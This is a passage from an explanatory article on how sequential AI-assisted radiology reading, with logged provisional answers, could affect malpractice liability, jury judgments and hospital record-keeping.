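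The participants also answered alone, and discussion might widen the difference between the two groups. Suppose juries of twelve were drawn from people with the same opinions as the participants, and the side with the initial majority usually won. At least seven jurors would start on the patient's side in about 94% of juries if support for the patient were 75%, and in about 47% if it were 53%. These figures are not a forecast, because they leave out everything that lawyers and experts do in a trial, but a moderate difference between individuals can become a large one between juries.

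Most malpractice cases settle before a verdict, as Penn State notes. Lay opinion still matters in these cases because lawyers base settlements partly on what they expect a jury to do. It matters less in countries where judges decide malpractice cases without a jury, and neither experiment tested how judges react.

Both radiologists in the 2026 experiment rejected a correct AI flag. AJMC notes that nobody knows whether reading twice would also reduce blame when the AI misses an abnormality. These are the cases in which automation bias causes harm, and in which a provisional judgment could count against the clinician who recorded it.

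### When the first answer was right

Suppose the radiologist in the brain-bleed case had recorded the bleed on the first reading. The AI then reported a normal scan, and the radiologist looked again, decided the bright spot was a harmless calcification, and changed the report to "no bleeding". A concurrent reader could make the same mistake, but there would be no record of an earlier, correct reading.

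| First answer | AI output | Final answer | What the record would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | Flagged | Missed | The radiologist looked twice and rejected a correct warning |
| Found | Not flagged | Missed | The radiologist had the right answer and gave it up |
| Missed | Not flagged | Missed | The radiologist and the AI made the same mistake separately |

Only the first row matches the 2026 experiment. The second row looks worse for the radiologist. In many cases of missed disease, the defence can argue that the abnormality was too faint for a careful reader to notice. It can't argue this if the radiologist's provisional answer was "bleeding present", and the patient's lawyer can ask why the radiologist trusted a computer over their own eyes. Lawyers can identify a negative consultation from the same record that researchers use.

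In the radiologist's defense, changing an opinion in light of new evidence is not careless in itself, and if the AI misses very few bleeds, a negative result is a good reason to doubt a faint finding. The record would also show that the software's mistake probably contributed to the radiologist's, which could shift some of the blame to the manufacturer. No one knows how jurors would weigh these points against the radiologist's correct first answer.

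This situation is not rare in experiments. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that his group had found AI errors leading radiologists to make mistakes on cases they got right without AI. Physicians often gave up correct answers in one of the language-model experiments, but the kidney specialists almost never did, so the legal risk would probably vary a great deal between departments.

Lawsuits would also give courts a skewed sample of these records, because courts would see the revisions and refusals that went badly but would hear about the successes only if someone raised them. Women whose cancers radiologists found because of PRAIM's safety net cannot sue over a cancer missed at that screening. But if a radiologist rejected the alert and the woman turns out to have cancer, the software's log may show that the radiologist marked the mammogram normal, received a warning, and marked it normal again.

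Clinicians who know this may change how they answer. Some could make their provisional answers vague, writing "possible bleed" wherever there is any doubt, so that they can't look wrong afterwards. Others could refuse to change a definite answer because the change would be on file. Sequential readers already lose some of the benefit of correct advice because they are reluctant to change their answers, and this would make them more reluctant.

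A hospital could delete provisional answers once the final report is signed so that they couldn't be used as evidence. But it would then be unable to check whether its AI does more harm than good, and it would lose the proof of two readings that made mock jurors more lenient. The deletion itself might also look suspicious. For the AI's output, Gleeson and colleagues recommend keeping detailed logs that tie each result to a date, time and software version. If a hospital kept those logs and deleted only the radiologist's first answer, a court could establish what the AI had reported but not whether it had changed the radiologist's mind. Whether a patient's lawyer could obtain a stored first answer would depend on local law, and possibly on whether the hospital kept it in the medical record or in a separate quality-control file.

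A small extension of the existing experiments would show how serious the danger is. One group of mock jurors would read about a radiologist who finds a bleed, then sees a negative AI result and changes the report. Another group would read about a radiologist who sees the negative result from the start and misses the same bleed. If jurors punished the first radiologist much more severely, sequential reading would protect clinicians who wrongly reject the AI but expose those who wrongly follow it to greater liability.
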